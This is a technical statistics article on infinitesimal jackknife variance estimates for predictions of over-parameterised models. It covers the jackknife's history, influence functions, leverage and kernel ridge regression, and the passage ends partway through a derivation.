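# Infinitesimal jackknife variance estimates and confidence intervals for predictions of over-parameterised regression models

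## What a confidence interval for a single prediction claims

The infinitesimal jackknife estimates how much a statistic would vary if someone collected the data again. It needs only the existing data, because it uses the statistic's sensitivity to each data point. In regression the statistic is often a single prediction. For example, a buyer might want to know how far to trust the price that a model trained on past examples predicts for a particular house. The infinitesimal jackknife gives that prediction a standard error, which yields a confidence interval. Statisticians have long understood when such intervals work for models with few parameters. It is much less settled when they work for neural networks, which usually have more parameters than training examples.

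The setting is as follows. There are n training pairs (x, y), drawn independently from one population. The input x is a list of numbers and the response y is a single number, with

y = f(x) + noise.

Here f is the regression function, so f(x) is the average response among all cases with input x. The noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Training on the n pairs produces a fitted model f̂. The test input x0 is fixed in advance, and the model's prediction there is f̂(x0).

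Once training ends, f̂(x0) is a fixed number, but it is random in the sense that another sample of n pairs would have produced a different one. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) simulated this in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. They chose a known function and a single test input, generated 100 fresh training sets, built an interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true value. That proportion estimates the method's coverage. If the true coverage is 95%, usually between 91 and 99 of the 100 intervals will contain the true value. The 95% describes the method over repeated samples, so someone with real data, who has one sample and one interval, cannot tell whether that interval contains the true value.

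### Where the error comes from

Training a network involves chance as well as data: the starting values of the parameters are random, and so is the order in which the training algorithm visits the examples. Two averages help to separate the causes of error. Let f̄(x0) be the average prediction over all these random choices, for the sample in hand, and let m(x0) be the average of f̄(x0) over all samples of size n. If y0 is a new response at x0, then

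y0 − f̂(x0) = [y0 − f(x0)] + [f(x0) − m(x0)] + [m(x0) − f̄(x0)] + [f̄(x0) − f̂(x0)].

The brackets hold, in order, the noise in the new response, the bias (with its sign reversed), the data variability and the procedural variability. After squaring and averaging, the cross terms vanish, because the noise and both kinds of variability average zero, the procedural part doing so within every sample. What remains is

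expected squared error = σ² + bias² + data variance + procedural variance.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use a decomposition of this kind to examine which terms popular uncertainty methods measure. Their running example is the deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. They trained 200 reference models, ten on each of 20 simulated datasets, and compared the spread of these models with that of a ten-member ensemble. The ensemble captured only the procedural variance, because all its members are trained on the same sample. Close agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that training on a new sample would give the same prediction.

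Bias is harder to detect because retraining on the same data doesn't reveal it. Part of it is approximation error, since the model family may not contain a function close to f. This error remains even with infinite data and perfectly stable training (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026).

The rest is estimation bias, which comes from the finite sample and from regularisation, meaning any technique that keeps a model from fitting the data too closely. Estimation bias is the main concern for wide networks because they can approximate any continuous function. In a simulated example by Jiménez and colleagues, the true curve was hard to learn in a region with almost no noise. The ensemble missed the curve there, but its estimate of the uncertainty in its own fit was low, and it treated the discrepancy as noise.

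Machine-learning papers often sort these terms into "aleatoric" uncertainty (the noise) and "epistemic" uncertainty (the rest). Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that measures of both kinds follow from the choice of model and loss function and need no separate definition. This division is too coarse for confidence intervals because it groups bias with variance, and the two harm an interval in different ways.

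### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval for a prediction is a range meant to contain f(x0), or the value at x0 of some other fixed target function, while a prediction interval is meant to contain the new response y0. Heskes (1996) drew this distinction for neural networks in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, where a confidence interval concerns the distribution of f(x0) − f̂(x0) and a prediction interval concerns the distribution of y0 − f̂(x0), which also includes the noise.

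A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, the prediction has standard error 0.1, and both are roughly normal. The 95% confidence interval then extends 0.20 either side of the prediction, and the 95% prediction interval extends 1.97. Halving the standard error, which typically takes four times the data, halves the width of the confidence interval but narrows the prediction interval only to 1.96 either side. A prediction interval can therefore contain 95% of new house prices even if the prediction at its centre is a poor estimate of the average price. The infinitesimal jackknife estimates the variance of f̂(x0), so on its own it supports a confidence interval, but a prediction interval also requires an estimate of the noise.

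### Coverage at one input and coverage on average

Coverage can refer to one fixed input x0, or to an average over test inputs drawn from the population. A method with 95% average coverage can have much lower coverage for some inputs. For example, it might cover 99% of the time on nine tenths of the inputs and only 59% of the time on the remaining tenth.

Average coverage of new responses is easy to achieve. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a method that trains the model on half the data, computes the absolute errors on the other half, and uses roughly their 95th percentile as the half-width of every interval. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, these prediction intervals have at least 95% average coverage at any sample size, however bad the model.

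Coverage at a given input is much harder to guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, for continuous inputs, a method can guarantee it for new responses under every distribution only if its intervals have infinite expected length. Similarly, Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, the width of confidence intervals for f cannot shrink to zero when inputs are continuous. A useful interval at x0 therefore requires assumptions about f, usually about its smoothness. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) cites Low's 1997 finding that an interval at a fixed point cannot adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness. Some adaptation becomes possible if coverage is required only at "most" inputs.

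In practice, intervals often fail at particular inputs, and these tend to be where f bends sharply. *A simple bootstrap method for constructing nonparametric confidence bands for functions* (2013) compares three methods on a function with a bump, and all three had difficulty near the bump. In *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026), which studies networks whose inner weights stay at random values, some intervals covered less than 50% of the time near a sharp peak. The likely cause, which Heskes had already identified, is that networks trained on finite data tend to smooth peaks away.

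### What the interval needs

The usual 95% confidence interval has the form

f̂(x0) ± 1.96 × (estimated standard error).

The interval uses 1.96 because a normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The interval has asymptotically exact coverage if the probability that it contains its target tends to 95% as n grows.

Write s for the true standard deviation of f̂(x0) and ŝ for its estimate. The error of the prediction, measured in estimated standard errors, is

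(f̂(x0) − f(x0)) / ŝ = [ (f̂(x0) − m(x0)) / s + (m(x0) − f(x0)) / s ] × (s / ŝ).

Each of the three fractions on the right corresponds to something the interval needs:

- **An approximately normal estimate.** The fraction (f̂(x0) − m(x0)) / s must tend to a standard normal variable. Proofs usually show that f̂(x0) behaves like an average of n independent contributions, one per training point, and then apply the central limit theorem.
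- **A consistent variance estimate.** The ratio s / ŝ must tend to 1. If ŝ is half of what it should be, the interval reaches only 0.98 true standard errors each way and covers about 67% of the time. This is the requirement that the infinitesimal jackknife is designed to meet.
- **A bias that is small relative to the standard error.** The fraction (m(x0) − f(x0)) / s must tend to zero. A bias that merely shrinks as n grows is not enough; it must shrink faster than s.

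The cost of bias is easy to calculate when the other two requirements hold. Let t be the bias divided by the standard error. The interval then covers with probability

Φ(t + 1.96) − Φ(t − 1.96),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the bias equals one standard error, this is Φ(2.96) − Φ(−0.96) = 0.998 − 0.169, or about 83%.

| Bias ÷ standard error | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
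|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% |
| 0.5 | 92.1% |
| 1 | 83.0% |
| 1.38 | 71.9% |
| 2 | 48.4% |
| 3 | 14.9% |

If bias alone were to blame for coverage below 50% near a sharp peak, it would have to be about two standard errors there.

More training data can lower an interval's coverage even as the prediction becomes more accurate, because the interval narrows around a biased value. Suppose the bias stays at 0.05 and the standard error is 1/√n. With 100 training points, the bias is 0.5 standard errors and a 95% interval has 92% coverage. Coverage falls to 83% with 400 points and 48% with 1,600.

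The usual way to tune the amount of smoothing, minimising mean squared error, does not remove the problem, because it balances bias against variance and leaves the two of similar size. *Coverage Error Optimal Confidence Intervals for Local Polynomial Regression* (2018) makes this point for methods that fit a curve locally around x0, where the best setting for prediction leaves too much bias for the standard interval. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, calculate that in a common case the worst-case bias at this setting is half a standard error, which gives the 92.1% coverage in the table. Averaging over a neighbourhood 50% wider raises the ratio of worst-case bias to standard error to 1.38 and lowers coverage to 71.9%.

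One remedy is to smooth less than is best for prediction, but the intervals then shrink more slowly as data accumulate. Armstrong and Kolesár prefer to keep the estimate that is best for prediction and widen the interval, using 2.18 in place of 1.96 in that common case. The user must state a bound on how sharply f can curve, and choosing one from the data would require further assumptions. They also object to defining asymptotically exact coverage one function at a time, because the sample size at which coverage gets close to 95% may then depend on f. At any given n, there can be functions for which coverage is far from 95%. Their "honest" intervals have coverage that approaches the nominal level uniformly over a whole class of functions.

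Much of the work on networks does not account for bias. Heskes assumed that bias is negligible and acknowledged that this generally makes the intervals too narrow. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares*, bound only the random part of the error, and note that many standard methods, including those based on the bootstrap, also do not control bias. An interval can instead be built for the function that the training method would approach with unlimited data, which removes any bias that would persist in that limit. The interval is then valid for that function, and for f only to the extent that the two agree at x0.

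### More parameters than data

A model is over-parameterised if it has more adjustable parameters, p, than training points, n. It interpolates if it fits the training responses exactly, so that every residual (the training error at a point) is zero. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can interpolate ten points with distinct inputs. Over-parameterised models can often interpolate, but they need not, because a penalty on large parameters can keep the residuals away from zero.

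All three requirements are then in doubt. Classical proofs of normality hold p fixed while n grows, and expand the training loss around a single best parameter vector. When p exceeds n and there is no penalty, infinitely many vectors are typically equally good, and the one that training reaches can depend on the random start. Huang and colleagues add that a network's loss is not convex, so training may not find a minimum. Their method for constructing an exact interval begins by removing the procedural variability.

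Classical variance estimates use the residuals to estimate the noise. When a model interpolates its training data, the residuals are zero however noisy the responses were, so a formula based on them can return a standard error of zero. The problem appears in milder form well before a model interpolates. In a test by Heskes with 50 training points, prediction intervals meant to cover 68% of new responses covered 58% when they relied on training residuals and ignored the uncertainty of the fit. Using errors on held-out points and accounting for the uncertainty of the fit raised coverage to 65%, and most of the gain came from the held-out errors.

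Bias can be seen most clearly in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on the squared size of the coefficients. For true coefficients θ and fixed training inputs, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori give the bias at x0 as

−λ x0ᵀ Σ⁻¹ θ,

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs plus λ times the identity matrix. If p exceeds n, there are directions in which no training input has any component. In those directions Σ is just λ times the identity, λ cancels, and the model misses the whole contribution of θ. Reducing the penalty does not help, and the size of the loss depends on coefficients about which the training data carry no information.

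## The jackknife and its derivative form, 1949 to the 1980s

The infinitesimal jackknife supplies the variance estimate, one of the three things an interval needs. It descends from a method for reducing bias that Maurice Quenouille introduced in 1949 and refined in 1956. In 1958 John Tukey showed that the same calculations give a standard error. He named the method the jackknife because, like a pocketknife, it is a rough tool with many uses.

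The jackknife recomputes an estimate n times, leaving out a different data point each time. Let T be the estimate from all n points, T₍ᵢ₎ the estimate without point i, and T₍·₎ the average of the n leave-one-out estimates. Suppose that T has bias B/n for some constant B. The leave-one-out estimates use n − 1 points, so their bias is B/(n − 1), and the quantity (n − 1)(T₍·₎ − T) averages exactly B/n. Quenouille's correction subtracts it from T. Tukey's variance estimate is

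V_jack = ((n − 1)/n) Σ (T₍ᵢ₎ − T₍·₎)².

An ordinary sample variance would divide the sum by n − 1. The jackknife needs a much larger multiplier because any two leave-one-out samples share nearly all their points, so their estimates differ far less than estimates from separate samples would. For the sample mean, T₍ᵢ₎ − T₍·₎ equals (x̄ − xᵢ)/(n − 1), so the formula gives the usual estimate, the sample variance divided by n.

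### From deletion to differentiation

The derivative version comes from a Bell Laboratories memorandum, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972). Jaeckel gave each data point a weight and treated the estimate as a function T(w₁, …, wₙ) of the weights. Equal weights of 1/n reproduce the original estimate, and only the relative sizes of the weights affect the result.

Leaving out point i cuts its weight from 1/n to zero. Jaeckel reduced the weight by a small amount ε instead, and let ε shrink to zero. The result is a derivative, the influence of point i:

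IFᵢ = ∂T/∂wᵢ, evaluated at equal weights.

Because scaling all the weights together has no effect, the n influences sum to zero. To first order, leaving out point i changes the estimate by −IFᵢ/n. Putting these approximate changes into the jackknife formula, with the multiplier that belongs to the limit ε → 0, gives

V_IJ = (1/n²) Σ IFᵢ².

For the sample mean, IFᵢ is xᵢ − x̄, and V_IJ is (n − 1)/n times the textbook variance estimate. Jaeckel conceded that the constants were somewhat arbitrary. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Luo and Ji, 2026) divides by n(n − 1) instead of n², which removes the discrepancy.

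The formula also has a justification that does not go through the jackknife. Let F be the population distribution and F̂ the sample distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each observed point zᵢ. The estimate is then T(F̂), and its target is T(F), the value that the same procedure would give if applied to the whole population. If T is smooth,

T(F̂) − T(F) ≈ (1/n) Σ IF(zᵢ; F),

where IF(z; F) is the derivative of T at F as a little probability moves to the point z. The terms on the right are independent and have mean zero, so the variance of their average is E[IF(z; F)²]/n. Both the expectation and the derivative depend on the unknown F. Replacing F by F̂ in both places gives V_IJ.

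Quenouille's bias correction addresses only the difference between T(F) and the average of T(F̂), not any difference between T(F) and the regression function at x0.

Jaeckel credited the function IF(z; F) to Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation, where Hampel called it the influence curve. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) used it to study how sensitive estimates are to small departures from an assumed model. The mean's influence function, for example, grows without limit as z moves away from the rest of the data, whereas the median's is bounded.

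Bradley Efron then connected these ideas to the bootstrap, which draws n points from the sample with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. Each bootstrap sample gives the original points random weights, so a point drawn twice has weight 2/n. The bootstrap variance of the estimate's linear approximation in these weights is exactly V_IJ. Efron (1979) noted that this linear expansion is closely related to Jaeckel's work. Two years later, Efron compared eight ways to estimate a standard error and showed that the infinitesimal jackknife, influence-function methods and the delta method (the usual first-order formula for the variance of a smooth function) are identical. *The jackknife, the bootstrap and other resampling plans* (Efron, 1982) brought this work together and grew out of ten lectures at Bowling Green State University in June 1980.

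### Models fitted by minimising a loss

A sample mean is an explicit function of the weights on the observations, whereas a trained model depends on them only through an optimisation. The model's derivative with respect to these weights still has a closed form.

Let f_θ be the model with parameter vector θ, of length p, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss at training point i. Training on weighted data minimises Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ). (If there is a penalty, count it inside every ℓᵢ, so that only relative weights matter.) At the minimum θ̂(w) the gradient is zero:

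Σⱼ wⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂(w)) = 0.

This holds for every set of weights close to the original ones, so the derivative of the left side with respect to wᵢ is zero too. The weight wᵢ enters once directly, as the multiplier of its own term, and again through θ̂(w). The chain rule gives

∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) + [Σⱼ wⱼ ∇²ℓⱼ(θ̂)] ∂θ̂/∂wᵢ = 0.

At equal weights the bracket is H, the average Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives. If H is invertible, the influence of point i on the parameters is

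IFᵢ(θ̂) = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).

Giving a point extra weight therefore moves the parameters so that the loss at that point falls. They move furthest along directions in which the total loss is nearly flat. Jaeckel gave the one-parameter case in 1972.

One more use of the chain rule carries this to the prediction f̂(x0). Let g₀ be the gradient of f_θ(x0) with respect to θ, evaluated at θ̂. The influence of point i on the prediction is −g₀ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, and the variance estimate becomes

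V_IJ = (1/n²) Σ (g₀ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ)² = g₀ᵀ H⁻¹ [ (1/n²) Σ ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ ] H⁻¹ g₀.

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, because the matrix of gradients lies between two inverse Hessians. For a single test input, the main computation is solving one system of p equations for H⁻¹g₀. The rest is one inner product per training point.

An older formula estimates the variance as g₀ᵀH⁻¹g₀/n. It is correct if the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a true model, because the average of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ then approaches the same limit as H. If the model is wrong, the two limits generally differ, and more data does not remove the discrepancy. Luo and Ji tested the effect on Bayesian standard errors in simulations where the errors had heavy tails and a variance that depended on the inputs. The posterior standard deviation, the usual Bayesian measure, was substantially too small. The infinitesimal jackknife stayed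 close to the bootstrap and, by their estimate, needed roughly a sixtieth of the computation in typical settings.

### Linear regression and leverage

Linear regression shows exactly how the derivative differs from refitting. Take the loss ½(yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)². Its gradient is −rᵢxᵢ, where rᵢ is the residual, and H is XᵀX/n, where the rows of X are the training inputs. The influence of point i on the prediction, divided by n, is

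aᵢrᵢ, with aᵢ = x0ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ.

The number aᵢ is also the weight that the prediction puts on response i, since f̂(x0) = Σ aᵢyᵢ. The infinitesimal jackknife variance is therefore

V_IJ = Σ aᵢ²rᵢ².

If the inputs are fixed and the noise is independent with variance σᵢ² at point i, the true variance is Σ aᵢ²σᵢ². The estimate replaces each unknown σᵢ² with a squared residual, so the noise variance can differ between points. Econometricians call this estimate HC0, where HC stands for "heteroskedasticity-consistent". Jaeckel derived the same form for the slope of a line and explained that a single squared residual may be far from the variance it replaces. The sum can still be accurate if no small group of points dominates it.

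The effect of actually leaving out a point also has a simple formula. Remove point i, refit, and let eᵢ be the error of the new model at that point. Adding a point that lies exactly on the refitted surface would not change the fit, so the new model is the one that least squares would produce from all n points with yᵢ lowered by eᵢ. Lowering yᵢ by eᵢ lowers the prediction at x0 by aᵢeᵢ. At xᵢ itself, the weight on response i is the leverage hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, so the prediction there falls by hᵢeᵢ. This means that eᵢ = rᵢ + hᵢeᵢ, and so

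eᵢ = rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

The leave-one-out change in the prediction is then aᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). Econometricians call the sum of the squares of these changes HC3. Tukey's formula differs only in subtracting the average of the leave-one-out predictions from each one, instead of the full-sample prediction, and in multiplying the sum of squares by (n − 1)/n.

The derivative and the refit can differ substantially when there are only three points. For x = 1, 2, 3 and y = 1, 3, 2, the least-squares line through the origin has slope Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ² = 13/14, so the prediction at x0 = 2 is 1.857. The last two columns show how much each point raises this prediction, calculated first from the derivative and then by refitting without the point.

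| Point (x, y) | Residual rᵢ | Leverage hᵢ | aᵢrᵢ | aᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| (2, 3) | 1.143 | 0.286 | 0.327 | 0.457 |
| (3, 2) | −0.786 | 0.643 | −0.337 | −0.943 |
| Sum of squares | | | 0.220 | 1.098 |

The infinitesimal jackknife variance is 0.220, while the squared leave-one-out changes sum to 1.098, five times as much. Tukey's version gives 0.682. Most of the gap between the first two figures comes from the point at x = 3. Its leverage is 0.643, so removing it changes the prediction 2.8 times as much as the derivative indicates, which makes the squared change 7.84 times as large. A point with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its small residual understates how much the fit depends on it.

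If the linear model is true and the noise has the same variance σ² at all three points, the true variance of the prediction is 0.286σ², and both sums are wrong on average. Leverage reduces the average squared residual from σ² to σ²(1 − hᵢ), so the infinitesimal jackknife averages 0.143σ², exactly half the true variance. The squared leave-one-out changes overcorrect by dividing each squared residual by (1 − hᵢ)², and their sum averages 0.651σ², or 2.3 times the true variance. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ would give the right average. *Jackknifing in Unbalanced Situations* (Hinkley, 1977) also found that, for unbalanced regression data, a weighted jackknife does better than one that treats all points equally.

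Higher derivatives can recover the effect of refitting. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, treat the infinitesimal jackknife as the first term of a Taylor series in the weights and give a recursive way to compute the later terms. In linear regression the series is aᵢrᵢ(1 + hᵢ + hᵢ² + …), which sums to the leave-one-out change. It converges slowly when the leverage hᵢ is high. For the point at x = 3, the true change is 0.943 in absolute value, while the first one, two and three terms sum to 0.337, 0.553 and 0.692.

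If XᵀX is invertible, the leverages in a linear regression sum to p, so their average is p/n. If p stays fixed while n grows, the average leverage tends to zero, and HC0 and HC3 converge to each other as long as no single point keeps a high leverage. If p grows in proportion to n, the difference between them persists.

### When the intervals are correct in large samples

Let θ* be the parameter vector that minimises the average loss over the whole population. The classical theory concludes that f̂(x0) is approximately normal around f_θ*(x0), and that V_IJ divided by the true variance tends to 1. The interval f̂(x0) ± 1.96√V_IJ then has asymptotically exact coverage of f_θ*(x0). This equals the regression function f(x0) if the model family contains f and the loss identifies it, as unpenalised squared error does. The theory requires four conditions:

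- The training points are independent draws from one population, and p stays fixed as n grows. The averages that make up H and the matrix of gradients then settle down to their population values.
- The population loss has a unique minimum, and it lies in the interior of the parameter space. Fits to different samples then approach the same parameters, and the gradient is zero at each fit. On a boundary it need not be.
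- The Hessian of the population loss is invertible at the minimum. Otherwise there are directions in which the loss is flat to second order, and −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ does not exist.
- The loss is smooth in θ, with second derivatives that vary continuously and gradients of finite variance, and the prediction is also smooth in θ.

Observations that come in clusters, such as pupils within schools, may not be independent. Luo and Ji handle this by computing one influence per cluster and summing over the clusters, which requires a large number of clusters.

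Both normality and the variance estimate depend on smoothness. Normality requires the linear approximation to hold at F, the population distribution, so that the error of the estimate behaves like an average of independent terms. The variance estimate uses the derivative at F̂ because F is unknown. F̂ approaches F as n grows, but the derivative at F̂ approaches the derivative at F only if the derivative is continuous there.

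A function of the sample mean x̄ shows how the two can come apart. Suppose the population mean is zero, and the estimate is g(x̄) with

g(u) = u + u² sin(1/u), and g(0) = 0.

This function has derivative 1 at zero, since the second term is at most u² in size. In large samples g(x̄) is therefore approximately normal, with the same variance as x̄. Away from zero the derivative is 1 + 2u sin(1/u) − cos(1/u), which oscillates between about 0 and 2 as u approaches zero. The infinitesimal jackknife multiplies the estimated variance of x̄ by the square of the derivative at the observed x̄. The resulting estimate can be anywhere from almost zero to about four times the true variance, and this range does not narrow as the sample grows.

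*Asymptotic equivalence of the jackknife and infinitesimal jackknife variance estimators* (Gottlieb, 2003) explains that an estimate is asymptotically normal if T is Hadamard differentiable at F. Hadamard differentiability means that one linear approximation works along every path of distributions converging smoothly to F. But the result Gottlieb cites for the consistency of the jackknife variance assumes a continuous derivative. Jaeckel had proved, for populations with finitely many possible values, that continuous derivatives near F are enough for normality and for the consistency of both the jackknife and infinitesimal jackknife variance estimates.

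Gottlieb also bounds the difference between the two estimates for a smooth function g of the sample mean. If the derivative of g changes by at most a constant times |u − v| between any two points u and v, and the data have a finite fourth moment, the estimates of n times the variance differ by an amount of order 1/n. The fivefold gap in the three-point example would therefore shrink with more points of the same kind.

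The median is the standard case where the jackknife fails. With an even number of points, leaving one out moves the median to one of the two middle observations. The jackknife variance therefore depends only on the distance between these two, so its randomness does not average out as the sample grows. According to *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation*, the remedy for such estimates is to delete more points at a time, increasing the number with the sample size at a rate that depends on how rough the estimate is.

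### The direction and size of the error in finite samples

A consistent variance estimate can still be too high or too low at a given n. Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, proved that the jackknife is biased upward as an estimate of the variance of a statistic computed from n − 1 points. The theorem requires neither smoothness nor a large sample. Park and Wager (2026), in *Neyman Jackknife*, state the result for Tukey's formula, whose expected value is at least the variance of T₍·₎, the average of the leave-one-out estimates. They point out that the variance of T₍·₎ need not equal the variance of T, the estimate people report.

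A closely related inequality does apply to T. For any function of n independent points with finite variance,

Var(T) ≤ Σ E[(T − T₍ᵢ₎)²].

Efron and Stein's method splits T into a sum of effects of single points, pairs, triples and so on, and Var(T) is the sum of the variances of these effects. For each i, part of T's variance remains when all the points except i are known. The sum of these remaining variances over i includes the variance of each single-point effect once, each pair effect twice and each triple effect three times, so it is at least Var(T). The best guess at T without knowing point i is its conditional mean given the other points, and the mean squared error of this guess is the remaining variance. Refitting without point i gives another guess, whose mean squared error is at least as large.

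The bound applies whatever the value of p, and it applies to the same sum of squared changes that came to 1.098 in the example. It holds only on average, so the estimate from a particular sample can still be too small. It can also be very loose, because when leaving out a point shifts the fit systematically, the squared change includes that shift. Park and Wager extend the idea to randomised experiments in which treating one person affects others. They leave out sets of treatments together with every outcome those treatments may affect. *Iterated Jackknives and Two-Sided Variance Inequalities* (2019) applies the jackknife repeatedly to obtain both lower and upper bounds on the variance.

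The infinitesimal jackknife has no such guarantee. In the three-point example with equal noise variance, its estimate averaged half the true variance. It is also too low on average for any least-squares fit of a true linear model with fixed inputs and equal noise variance, because the squared residuals it uses are on average smaller than the noise variance: E[rᵢ²] = σ²(1 − hᵢ).

How far the derivative can be from refitting is the subject of Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*. They consider any model that solves a weighted gradient equation, and rescale the weights so that each original weight is 1. For new weights w, the linear approximation to the refitted parameters is

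θ̂_IJ(w) = θ̂ − H⁻¹ (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1)∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).

Their bound holds for the dataset in hand, without assuming that it is a random sample. It depends on three main quantities. The first, C_op, bounds the size of the inverse Hessian over the whole parameter space. L_h limits how fast the Hessians change near θ̂. Finally, δ is the most by which the new weights can change the average gradient or the average Hessian, at any parameter value. If δ is small enough, then

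‖θ̂_IJ(w) − θ̂(w)‖ ≤ 2 C_op² C_IJ δ², where C_IJ = 1 + p C_w L_h C_op

and C_w bounds the root-mean-square weight. The error is of second order in δ, as expected for a linear approximation.

When one point, or any fixed number of points, is left out and the individual gradients stay bounded, δ is of order 1/n and the error is of order 1/n². The parameters change by an amount of order 1/n, so the relative error vanishes as n grows. If only the average squared gradient stays bounded, the error bound is of order 1/n, which is no smaller than the effect of removing a typical point. The bound also depends on the number of parameters, through C_IJ, and on powers of C_op up to the third, so a nearly flat direction in the loss can make the bound useless long before the Hessian becomes singular.

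Giordano and colleagues tested the linear approximation in cross-validation, which estimates a model's error on new data from its errors at left-out points. On 50 simulated datasets for each of two regression models with 100 coefficients, the approximation consistently gave lower error estimates than exact leave-one-out refitting, though the difference was small compared with the improvement over the training error. Lower estimates would be expected from leverage, since the linear approximation understates how much a fit relies on each of its points. The approximation took about a tenth of the time that exact refitting did.

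They also applied it to a model of gene expression in mice with about 39,000 parameters. Inverting a dense Hessian of that size would have been impractical, but most entries of this one were zero. Computing the Hessian took about 360 seconds, compared with 42 seconds for the original fit. When many points were left out, exact refitting took up to ten times as long as the approximation. The approximation performed poorly when the optimiser stopped where the gradient was still fairly large, as simpler optimisers often did. Its derivation assumes that the gradient is zero, which is not the case when training stops early.

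## Exact coverage for kernel ridge regression, 2007 to 2023

The classical theory requires a fixed number of parameters and an invertible Hessian. Kernel ridge regression may have infinitely many parameters, but its penalty keeps the Hessian invertible. Between 2007 and 2023, several papers used this fact to show that infinitesimal jackknife intervals for such models can have asymptotically exact coverage of the regularised target, the function that the penalised fit approaches with unlimited data. This target generally differs from the regression function f.

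### A model with infinitely many parameters

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), equals 1 when the inputs are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernels can also compare inputs that are not lists of measurements. *Kernel Ridge Regression Inference with Applications to Preference Data* (Singh and Vijaykumar, 2023) describes a kernel for employment histories, which record whether a person had a job in each of 25 years. This kernel equals e⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of years in which two histories differ.

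Every valid kernel is an inner product of features of the two inputs. If x consists of two numbers, (xᵀx′ + 1)² is the inner product of six features: the two numbers, their squares, their product and a constant, each suitably scaled. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so a linear model in those features has infinite p.

A kernel also defines a space H of functions, which contains the sums Σ αᵢk(·, xᵢ) and their limits. The norm ‖f‖ in this space is large when f takes very different values at similar inputs. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function in H that minimises

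(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖².

The solution is a combination of the n functions k(·, xᵢ), one per training input. Any part of f orthogonal to all of them would leave the training predictions unchanged and only increase the penalty. Solving for the n coefficients gives

f̂(x0) = k(x0)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y,

where K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x0) is the vector of kernel values between x0 and each training input, and y is the vector of responses. K has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive λ makes K + nλI invertible. The fit is then unique even if p is infinite. With the kernel xᵀx′, the formula reduces to ordinary ridge regression.

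### The influence of one point on a whole function

Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, derived the influence function for models of this type. They allowed any convex loss ℓ(y, f(x)) that is twice continuously differentiable in the prediction, subject to a limit on how fast it grows. Write ℓ′ and ℓ″ for its derivatives with respect to the prediction, k_x for the function k(·, x), and f_λ for the minimiser of the penalised loss over the whole population. The influence of a point z = (x, y) is

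IF(z) = −ℓ′(y, f_λ(x)) S⁻¹k_x + E[ℓ′(Y, f_λ(X)) S⁻¹k_X].

Here S is the Hessian of the penalised loss, which turns a function g into

Sg = 2λg + E[ℓ″(Y, f_λ(X)) g(X) k_X].

The first term of IF(z) has the same form as −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ in a model with finitely many parameters, and the second term makes the influences average to zero. IF(z) is a function, and its value at x0 is the influence of z on the prediction at x0.

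The term 2λg makes infinite p manageable. Because ℓ is convex, ℓ″ is never negative, so the curvature of the penalised loss is at least 2λ in every direction. This rules out the flat directions that break the classical theory when p exceeds n, and it means the inverse of S has size at most 1/(2λ), however many features the kernel has.

Christmann and Steinwart studied robustness to outliers. With squared loss, −ℓ′ is twice the residual, so a point's influence grows without limit as its response moves away from the fit. If the kernel is bounded, a loss with bounded slope keeps the influence bounded. In one example, moving one of 101 points scattered around a straight line to (−2, 100) disturbed the squared-loss fit much more than a fit whose loss grows only linearly. The infinitesimal jackknife squares the influences, so with squared loss a single outlier can also dominate the variance estimate.

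### Normality around the regularised target

A formula for the influence function does not prove that the linear approximation built from it is accurate. Hable (2010), in *Asymptotic Normality of Support Vector Machine Variants and Other Regularized Kernel Methods*, supplied that proof. Let λ_n be the penalty used with n points and λ0 > 0 its limit. For squared loss, the regularised target f_λ0 is the function in H that minimises

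E[(Y − f(X))²] + λ0‖f‖².

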